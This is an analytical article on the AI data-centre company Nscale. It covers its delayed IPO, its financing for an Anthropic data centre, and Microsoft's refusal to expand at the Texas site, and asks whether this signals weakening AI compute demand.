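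### The case against counting on unbuilt sites

The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls Nscale a "puny" newcomer among neoclouds, despite its rapid growth and large backlog of contracts. The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) similarly describes the company's potential as "untested". Both criticisms concern Nscale's ability to build, and the size of its contracts is weak evidence of that ability. A customer that pays only on delivery risks little money by signing with an inexperienced supplier, though it may end up short of capacity.

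Customers have also changed their minds before Nscale finished building, as OpenAI did in Norway and Britain. 李 reports that Microsoft stepped in at Narvik and that Google planned to replace OpenAI in Britain. Demand has so far been strong enough for Nscale to replace some of the customers it lost, but new customers don't shorten construction delays.

The closest Nscale's prospectus comes to a reply is that its contracts fix prices for years and that it controls the land, power, data centres and computers. Fixed prices protect Nscale if the market falls, but they do not help it finish a site. Controlling each stage could help, but Nscale depends on Ionic for power at Barstow, and it could not get a grid connection at Loughton even though it owned the land.

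Nscale doubled the number of GPUs it had running between August and November, and its active contracts are worth almost 13 times as much as at the end of 2025. Those contracts would have to grow another 16-fold to match the November total. Texas will be the first large test of its ability to deliver, because Microsoft has ordered twice as many GPUs there as Nscale now has running across all its sites.

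## What has happened to Nscale's stock market listing and financing?

Bloomberg reported on 3 December 2026 that Nscale had put off its New York listing from 2026 to 2027, most likely to March. Investors had suggested a valuation between half and two-thirds of what Nscale wanted. The company also needs at least $30 billion to build the data centre it has promised Anthropic, about ten times what it hoped to raise by listing. Microsoft's refusal in Texas probably contributed little to the delay, though its exit from Loughton may have contributed more.

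### The plan and the filing

Bloomberg reported on 21 August that Nscale aimed to raise up to $3 billion in an IPO, possibly as soon as September, according to PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars*. Nscale filed its S-1 on 18 September and applied to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. The Financial Times put the valuation at up to $35 billion, according to ServerNews' *Британский необлачный провайдер Nscale подал заявку на IPO в США* (2026).

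Nscale hoped investors would value the whole company at $35 billion. The "$35 billion listing" in headlines refers to that valuation, not to the amount Nscale wanted to raise. At that valuation, $3 billion of shares would have been about 9% of the company.

The valuation was still ambitious, at 2.4 times the $14.6 billion that Nscale announced in March. Much of what Nscale had gained since then was new contracts, most importantly with Anthropic. Investors would pay the higher price only if they believed that Nscale would build the computing capacity it had sold.

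### The money raised before the listing

The Next Web reported that in early September Nscale was seeking up to $3.5 billion from Nvidia and Third Point, an American hedge fund. Nscale raised $3.36 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*. Other investors included Apollo, Citadel and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council.

Third Point led the round, but Nvidia promised most of the money. Dina reports that Nscale's first prospectus disclosed $1 billion from Nvidia, but the actual commitment was $2 billion. The other investors therefore put in about $1.4 billion combined. Half of Nvidia's money was not due until around 16 November, according to EconoTimes.

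The investors bought convertible notes that will turn into shares when the listing is complete, at a double-digit percentage discount to the IPO price. The price they pay for the shares stops rising once Nscale's valuation exceeds $30 billion. Nvidia's shares will have no voting rights.

Suppose the discount is 15% (an invented figure). If Nscale lists at $30 billion, the noteholders pay as if it were worth $25.5 billion. At $35 billion they still pay that price, so their $3.36 billion buys shares worth about $4.6 billion. At $17.5 billion they pay as if Nscale were worth $14.9 billion and get shares worth about $4 billion. They make a paper profit in all three cases. A low valuation hurts the existing shareholders instead, because Nscale has to issue the noteholders about 23 new shares for every 100 existing ones at $17.5 billion, compared with 13 at $30 billion.

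The notes remain debt until Nscale lists. The $2.36 billion it had raised from them by the end of September probably made up more than two-fifths of the $5.5 billion it then owed, so listing would have cut its debt as well as bringing in cash.

### From autumn 2026 to March 2027

The first public sign of a delay came on 10 November, when The Telegraph reported that Nscale's executives were considering whether to postpone the listing until 2027. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Coglianese, 2026, *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*).

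Nscale amended its prospectus two days later but left the price range and the number of shares blank. A company about to sell shares has to fill in both, so the amendment is consistent with The Telegraph's report. It kept Nscale's paperwork current without committing the company to a date.

Bloomberg reported in December that Nscale was considering the first quarter of 2027 for its listing, though the date could still change, according to 东方财富网's Chinese account of the story, *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026). Management had wanted a valuation above $30 billion, but investors suggested $16–19 billion.

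That range is 10–30% above the March valuation. If it includes the $3.36 billion from the convertible notes, the rest is roughly $13–16 billion, about the same as in March. Investors would then be assigning almost no value to the Anthropic contract, which increased the value of Nscale's order book by about three-quarters.

Listing at a lower valuation would also cost the present owners more. To raise $3 billion, Nscale would have to sell 16–19% of itself instead of 9%. Aker's 22.68% stake would be worth about $6.8 billion at a $30 billion valuation and $3.6–4.3 billion at the valuations investors suggested, before any dilution. The largest shareholders therefore have good reason to wait if they expect the market to recover.

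### What the $30 billion is for

Nscale must raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity to complete one 460 MW data centre for Anthropic in West Virginia, or about $65 million per megawatt.

Most of the money will go on equipment. The shell of a data centre costs about $12 billion per gigawatt, or about $5.5 billion for this building, according to an industry estimate cited in 龙's *英伟达出手背书新兴云厂商*. That leaves at least $24 billion, mainly for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems and the equipment around them.

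Lenders rarely finance a whole project. If they covered 80%, as in the first section's hypothetical project, Nscale would have to find $6 billion itself. It had $3.6 billion in cash at the end of September and was due another $1 billion from Nvidia, but its other sites need some of that money. An IPO would have covered much of the shortfall. People familiar with the plans also told Bloomberg that a listing would give Nscale access to more kinds of debt.

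Nscale has already arranged several billion dollars of loans, but most of them are for other sites. In July, 12 banks agreed to a $900 million revolving credit facility (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out*). In August, Nscale closed two loans, one for Texas and one for Madison, North Carolina. The September prospectus showed no binding commitments for the Anthropic infrastructure, according to *Nvidia Considers Billions in Credit Backing for Nscale’s Anthropic Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

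| Source of money | Amount | Status | Use for the Anthropic building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan of February 2026 | $1.4 billion | Committed | Little or none; mainly for chips in Europe |
| Narvik loan | $790 million | Committed | None |
| Revolving credit | $900 million | Committed | Possible, but it also has to cover general needs |
| Texas loan | Up to $1.85 billion | Committed | None |
| Madison loan | Up to $1.2 billion | Committed | None |
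| Convertible notes | $3.36 billion | $2.36 billion raised by September; $1 billion due in November | Possible, since the notes are unsecured |
| Borrowing backed by Nvidia | Probably more than $5 billion | Under discussion in October | The building, but not the chips |
| IPO | Up to $3 billion | Postponed to 2027 | Possible |

Even if Nscale spent all the money from these possible sources on this one building, it would have about $12 billion. It would have to borrow the other $18 billion, mostly for chips, from lenders that have not yet committed.

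### If the money is late

Anthropic can leave the contract if Nscale misses a financing deadline or brings the project into service late, though a customer short of computing power might prefer to renegotiate. The right to leave would let Anthropic ask for a lower price. It also makes lenders more cautious, because they want a secure contract before they commit, and this one won't be secure until they do.

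Nscale's target for the West Virginia campus is the first half of 2028. A listing in March 2027 would leave at most 15 months, which is too little time for conventional construction, so Nscale has to pay for the early work with cash or private loans before the IPO.

A delay would cost Nscale the most if it came after the chips arrived. Interest on $30 billion at 9% would be about $225 million a month. Anthropic would owe nothing for capacity it could not use, so Nscale would also have to wait for about $620 million a month in payments.

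Nscale may soon have to raise even more money. Anthropic exercised a right to buy additional West Virginia capacity in late September, according to 金融界's *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026). This may be the second deal, worth about $45 billion, that the two companies were discussing in October. If the deal requires a similar building, Nscale would have to pay about $60 billion in total. It would strengthen the case for a high valuation but also double the amount Nscale has to finance.

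### How Nvidia's guarantee would work

At the end of October, The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of Nscale's debt. *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026) reported that a source then confirmed the talks to Bloomberg. Nvidia and Nscale had not signed anything, and the terms could still change.

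Nvidia would give lenders a residual value guarantee, which protects them if the building is worth less than they expect. Anthropic's contract lasts only six years, while a building lasts for decades, so a lender that spreads repayment over a longer period has to worry about who will rent the building after Anthropic leaves.

If Nscale stopped making its construction payments, Nvidia would make them and take over the site temporarily, then help find a buyer and a new tenant. With Nvidia guaranteeing the debt, Nscale could reportedly borrow at an investment-grade rating. Each percentage point off the interest rate would save Nscale about $55 million a year on $5.5 billion, but getting the loan at all is probably worth more to it than the lower rate.

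If Nscale defaulted while owing $5.5 billion on the building, and a buyer paid $4 billion for it, Nscale's shareholders would lose whatever they had put into the project. Under the usual form of this guarantee, Nvidia would cover the $1.5 billion shortfall, up to an agreed limit. The building's lenders would lose money only if the shortfall exceeded that limit or Nvidia could not pay. Anthropic would owe nothing, but would have to find its computing power elsewhere.

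Lenders who finance the chips would get no such protection, because the guarantee covers neither the chips nor the lease. They would depend on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the hardware. The guarantee would therefore solve only about $5.5 billion of the $30 billion financing problem. It might still make the rest easier to raise, since lenders won't finance chips without a building to house them.

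Nvidia would be taking on this risk to sell the many billions of dollars' worth of its chips that the building would hold. An investor quoted by 龙 also thought Nvidia wanted to stay close to Anthropic, which buys chips from several suppliers. But the guarantee, the $2 billion of notes and the existing support for the Barstow lease would bring Nvidia's exposure to Nscale to more than $8 billion, and a failure at Nscale would affect all three at once.

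Nvidia may also have become less willing to invest. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had promoted its investments in neoclouds, resigned on 12 November, the day Nscale amended its prospectus. Dina, citing The Information, writes that investors and founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals after he left.

Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, then said that a separate $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were all under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). A similar condition would be difficult for Nscale to meet, because it needs the guarantee to obtain its financing. The parties could get around this by signing everything on the same day, but then one hesitant lender could delay the whole package.

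### Can Nscale stay private?

Josh Payne, Nscale's chief executive, has said that the company can stay private, and its record partly supports him. Nscale arranged all its existing loans as a private company, and those for Texas and Madison received investment-grade ratings. It also raised $3.36 billion from private investors in September, when doubts about its unbuilt sites were already public.

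The prospectus is less reassuring about 2027. Nscale had earlier said its resources would last at least 12 months, but in November it said it would need additional funding in the coming year. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Justin Osofsky, Nscale's chief operating officer, has also slowed hiring until the IPO is complete.

The change is more likely due to spending on construction and chips, which can use up billions at a single site in a few months. Operating losses are an unlikely cause, because they averaged about $93 million a month over the first nine months of 2026, and Nscale's cash would last about three years at that rate.

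Payne's assurance and the prospectus's warning can both be true, because a private company can also raise money. But Nscale would have to raise several times as much privately as it did in September, when Nvidia provided most of the money. Without a listing, Nscale would probably have to depend even more on Nvidia or build less. The warning deserves more weight than Payne's assurance because Nscale is legally responsible for what its prospectus says.

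### Did Microsoft cause the delay?

Reports give two main reasons for the postponement: investors had become less confident about AI infrastructure, and Nscale had run into construction problems in Britain, Norway and elsewhere (东方财富网, *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设*, 2026). Neither refers to the Texas option.

The order of events also makes the Texas refusal an unlikely cause. Nscale had already missed the September date when the Financial Times reported the refusal on 5 November. Firmus, an Australian competitor, had withdrawn its own IPO application in early October. On 19 October the Chinese site 华尔街见闻, which also published 龙's article, reported in a headline that Nscale's valuation had nearly halved. Half of $35 billion is $17.5 billion, in the middle of the range Bloomberg later reported.

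Some investors may have known about Microsoft's refusal to expand the Texas contract before newspapers reported it, since Microsoft had made the decision months earlier. That could have lowered the price they were willing to pay. But Nscale had never counted the expansion option as income in its prospectus, and the investors who bought notes in September accepted a formula that allowed for a valuation of $30 billion or more.

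The refusal left Nscale with less money to raise. Equipping another 260 MW for Microsoft would have required about $17 billion at the West Virginia cost per megawatt. The expansion would have enlarged Nscale's order book, but also the financing gap that already worried investors. However, Microsoft's credit would have made the $17 billion easier to borrow than the money for Anthropic.

Loughton is a stronger candidate. Microsoft's exit became public on 18 October, the day before the headline about the valuation, and it confirmed that Nscale could lose a customer over a construction problem. Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in the UK and Ireland, said in an interview that month that the decision was related to Nscale's difficulty in getting a stable power supply, 金融界 reports. This gave investors reason to reconsider if they had treated a signed contract as near-certain income. But the grid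 delay came first, and it would have worried investors even if Microsoft had stayed.

The two stories may also have done more damage together than separately, because Microsoft appeared twice in three weeks to be leaving Nscale. Some reports exaggerated what had happened. 金融界 wrote that Microsoft had decided not to renew its Texas contract, when it had only declined to expand it. Nscale wrote in the amended prospectus that it expected Microsoft to remain an important customer. The Telegraph reported the possible delay only five days after the Texas story, so the bad publicity may have influenced the final decision to wait.

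Nscale's shares do not trade, so no share price can settle the question. Aker's shares do trade, but they are an imprecise measure. Nscale is only Aker's second-largest holding, according to Data Centre Review, and oil prices or other investments can move Aker's shares on the same day as news about Nscale.

Competitors' share prices were changing quickly. CoreWeave rose by almost 25% on 11 November after good results and fell by about 7% the next day, when Huang resigned. Nebius fell by about 17% that day after a weak forecast. Both then fell heavily over the month. A company trying to set an IPO price that week would have struggled even with Microsoft's full support.

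The best explanation for the delay is therefore the difference between the price Nscale wanted and the price investors suggested. Part of that difference is due to falling confidence in the industry, and much of the rest is probably due to Nscale's late sites and unfunded Anthropic building. Signed financing for that building before March would help the listing more than a new promise from Microsoft.

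## Does the refusal mean that demand for AI computing power is weakening?

The refusal probably doesn't mean that demand is weakening. The Texas capacity that Microsoft gave up had no electricity yet, and Microsoft was short of computing power at the time. Anthropic was also agreeing to pay nearly twice as much per megawatt in West Virginia as Microsoft had paid in Texas. It is more worrying that lenders and investors doubt that companies like Nscale can pay for what they have promised to build.

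### The search for another tenant

Nscale was already discussing the spare Texas capacity with several major customers when the refusal became public, according to the Reuters source cited by EconoTimes. The source did not name them, and Nscale had not announced a tenant by early December 2026. A month without an announcement means little for a contract of this size, but the talks don't oblige any customer to sign.

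The site doesn't have the power for a new tenant. The 234 MW that Nscale leases today is for Microsoft. Nscale has agreed to lease another 89 MW once it exists, and has a right of first refusal on a further 377 MW. Equipment that Nscale is already financing would use about 41 MW of the 89.

The tenant would also need good enough credit for Nscale to borrow against its contract. At the West Virginia cost of about $65 million per megawatt, filling the 89 MW would cost about $5.8 billion, and filling all 466 MW would cost about $30 billion, which few companies' credit could support.

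### How a large site gets power from the Texas grid

Texas was rewriting its rules for large electricity users while Nscale and its landlord, Ionic Digital, waited for more power. Senate Bill 6, a recent state law, requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) to set standards for new or expanded connections at any site that needs more than 75 MW in total, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. Barstow already draws three times that, so the standards would presumably apply to the extra 89 MW.

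Under the PUCT's proposed rule, a developer must sign a preliminary agreement with the local utility before the detailed grid study can start. It must prove that it controls the site, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose any similar requests it has made elsewhere. Compute Law Blog, an anonymous legal site, reports that the developer must also provide financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. That would be about $23 million for the 466 MW, which is very little compared with the cost of the equipment.

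Another provision could cost more. According to BTW Media, large customers would start paying transmission charges as soon as grid capacity became available to them, possibly before their data centres opened. Ionic or Nscale would then be paying for capacity without a tenant to use it. The PUCT expected to finish the rule by December 2026.

The state also changed how it decides who gets power. In June 2026 the PUCT approved Batch Zero, a process in which the grid operator, ERCOT, studies requests of 75 MW or more together instead of one at a time. ERCOT works out how much power each location can take in each year through 2032 and divides it among the projects that qualify. It expected a final transmission plan for the batch in autumn 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026).

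Ionic wants 700 MW at Barstow by the end of 2027. If its expansion is in Batch Zero, that date was already optimistic in June. Ionic would have had only weeks or months between the final plan and its deadline, and ERCOT could have given it less power than it wanted, or the full amount in a later year. Microsoft, which is thought to have made its decision around June, could have seen the same timetable.

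### Abbott's pause

Governor Greg Abbott stopped the process on 3 August by ordering the PUCT and ERCOT to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection before any of them moved forward, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Each project has to disclose its subsidies, its owners, its electricity and water use, and what it does to protect its neighbours. DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) reports that ERCOT responded by postponing Batch Zero. ERCOT aimed to complete the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

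The order halts grid connections for pending projects but does not affect operating data centres, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. Barstow's existing 234 MW should be unaffected, because that connection dates from the bitcoin mine. The expansion has to wait unless ERCOT approved it between Ionic's June filing and the order.

*Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026) reports that about 300 large data centres could face delays, though many other projects fall outside the order. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is up to about $300,000 per megawatt, or $140 million for Barstow's missing 466 MW if the cost fell evenly. A developer could absorb that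 cost more easily than a tenant could accept an unknown start date.

Data centres may not be able to avoid the audits by generating their own power. One with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's process, according to Utility Dive. But gas turbines normally need an air permit from the state's environmental regulator, and on 21 September Abbott told that regulator to issue no permits to data centre projects until they had completed the audits.

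Batch Zero offers a third route, for customers who let ERCOT cut their power when the local grid is strained. Nscale and its tenant would have to agree on who pays for the lost hours. This route would suit a developer training a model better than one answering users' questions, because training can stop and resume.

### Hinojosa's pledge

Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott in the election on 3 November and takes office as governor on 19 January 2027. In July she called on him to halt data centres by executive order until the Legislature met (Hinojosa campaign, *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). On 22 October she promised that as governor she would stop all data centre approvals until lawmakers pass protections for Texans (The Dispute Index, *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals*, 2026).

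Her moratorium could last much longer than Abbott's, which is tied to the audits. Her campaign's *Data Centers* page says a temporary halt "is a scam" because Abbott could lift it the day after the election. She wants laws that would end subsidies, require union labour, ban non-disclosure agreements and make companies prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. In *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, Bickerton (2026) reports that she told a local television station the moratorium would cover "any new permits". These proposals don't threaten Microsoft's existing contract at Barstow.

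The Legislature meets in January for a regular session of at most 140 days, so new laws could pass by about the end of May 2027. Hinojosa's party will control the House, but a bill also has to pass the Senate. If the chambers don't agree, the next regular session is in 2029, although the governor can call a special one sooner. Even if a bill passes by the end of May, Ionic would have about seven months left in 2027 to get its approval, and two utility projects would also have to be finished. The extra power now seems more likely to arrive in 2028 or later.

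A long moratorium would make the expansion harder to rent out, but it could raise the value of the 234 MW that Nscale already has. Texas accounts for a quarter of the AI computing capacity planned in the United States, according to a CNN figure that Bickerton cites. If much of that stalls, tenants will compete for sites that already have a connection, in Texas or elsewhere.

### Reasons to think demand is weakening

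OpenAI is the best-known customer to have stepped back. In April 2026 it paused Stargate UK, under which it might have taken up to 31,000 GPUs from Nscale. At the 2025 price, those would have cost $3.7 billion, or 1.5% of the $250 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI blamed British energy costs and regulation, not a lack of users.

Still, the pause shows that OpenAI's demand depends on price, since the company gave up 31,000 chips over electricity bills.

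Lenders also see much more risk in some technology companies than in others. Insuring debt against default costs about five times as much for Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres, as for Microsoft. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, these prices imply a yearly default risk of roughly 0.9% for Microsoft and 4.6% for Oracle. Both figures are too high as forecasts, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk. The gap between the two prices is about 2.2% of the debt a year. A borrower that paid that much more than Microsoft on $30 billion of debt would owe an extra $660 million a year.

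Shareholders have started asking for proof that the spending will pay off, as the October sell-off in Alphabet and Meta showed. Investors suggested a low valuation for Nscale, perhaps because they doubted that it could build Anthropic's data centre or that Anthropic could pay for six years.

Share prices are an unreliable measure of demand for AI computing power. Nebius shares fell after a weak forecast in November, but a neocloud's forecast can be weak because its buildings are late. Texas politics also affects these companies. Bickerton reports that analysts at Baird named Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that a moratorium could hurt.

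A deeper reason for caution is that contracts react slowly to a change in demand. AI developers pay part of their rent with money from investors. If investors become less willing to fund them, the developers will sign fewer new contracts, but the old take-or-pay contracts will keep neoclouds' order books full for years. Nscale's $105.8 billion total therefore measures demand when customers signed, not current demand.

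### Reasons to think it is not

New contracts are better evidence of current demand than old ones, and Nscale's largest contract is recent. Anthropic signed it for 460 MW in August 2026, around the time Microsoft was giving up capacity, and exercised a right to more capacity in September.

Anthropic also agreed to a high price. Its contract comes to about $16 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $9 million for Microsoft's 2025 Texas contract. The Texas price equals about $2.40 per GPU per hour, assuming the contract lasts 5.7 years, Nscale's average, and the chips are available around the clock. Some of the increase must reflect newer chips, which do more work per megawatt, so Anthropic may not be paying more for the same amount of computing. But a seller with too few customers would be unlikely to get such terms.

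Two contracts are weak evidence about demand across the whole market. Hourly rental prices for GPUs would show a fall in demand sooner, because a neocloud with idle chips can cut them overnight, while the price in a six-year contract stays the same.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May 2026 that Microsoft would also lease a 700 MW data centre in Abilene, Texas, next to the main Stargate campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building. The lease covers as much capacity as Ionic hopes to have at its entire Barstow site. This makes it hard to believe that Microsoft had lost interest in Texas or in large blocks of capacity, though it may have agreed to the lease well before it turned Nscale down.

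Microsoft has said that demand exceeds its supply, and Google has said it is short of computing power. Both have an interest in saying so, because it helps justify their spending. Azure's 48% revenue growth is more convincing evidence of demand, because it reflects what customers paid.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had connection requests for more than 474 GW in August, over five times the state's record peak, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centres. This queue isn't overwhelming evidence of demand for computing power, because it includes developers who are still hoping to find a tenant. A developer can also apply at several sites and build at one, which is why the proposed rule includes a question about similar requests.

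### How much can one refusal show?

Microsoft's refusal is informative about demand only if it would have been much less likely in a strong market. As an invented example, suppose someone sees a 25% chance that demand is weakening. They think Microsoft would have declined the Texas option with 80% probability if demand were weak and 50% if it were strong, since the site had no power and Microsoft was building quickly elsewhere. The refusal should then raise their estimate from 25% to about 35%. If they put the chance of a refusal in a strong market at 70% instead, their estimate would rise only to about 28%.

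By the same calculation, the refusal would have been stronger evidence of weaker demand if Barstow had had its 700 MW connected and chips ready to install. Microsoft would rarely have turned down capacity that was ready to use if it were short of it.

One buyer can also leave without the market shrinking. When OpenAI gave up its Norwegian capacity, Microsoft took it, so demand for Nscale's chips there did not fall. Another buyer may likewise take the Texas capacity.

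### A shortage of customers, power or credit

Data centre projects can stall for lack of customers, power or credit. From outside, the results look similar, with an empty site and a postponed opening, but each cause leaves different evidence.

| Shortage | What it would look like | Evidence at Nscale |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Working capacity stands empty, and new contracts are cheaper than old ones | OpenAI dropped plans in two countries, but the newest large contract has the highest price |
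| Power | Signed projects stall, and customers move to sites that have electricity | Loughton has no grid supply until the 2030s, and the Texas expansion needs ERCOT's approval |
| Credit | Customers sign, but the builder cannot borrow enough to deliver | Nscale needs at least $30 billion for Anthropic's data centre and had no firm commitments in September |

A shortage of electricity best explains both Microsoft's refusal in Texas and its exit from Loughton. Nscale's larger problem is credit. It has signed customers for far more capacity than it can yet afford to build, so it is not short of customers.

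Credit is still available to some borrowers, as Microsoft's bond sale showed. The bonds are general corporate debt, so Microsoft can spend the money on anything and repay it from any of its income. Nscale mostly has to borrow against particular sites, chips and contracts, or sell notes that convert into shares. Lenders and investors were still willing to back Nscale in the third quarter, notably in Texas, where the first phase has power and Microsoft is the tenant.

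The shortages can also cause one another. Nscale cannot promise a tenant a date without an approved connection, and it cannot borrow without a tenant. Lenders who hesitate over the Anthropic building also have to judge whether an AI developer will still be paying its rent in 2033. If many of them doubt it, the shortage of credit may be an early sign that customers will become scarce later.

Barstow could eventually provide a clearer test of demand. If Ionic gets its power and Nscale still cannot rent out the capacity for at least the roughly $52 million per megawatt that Microsoft agreed to pay in 2025, a lack of grid power will no longer explain why.
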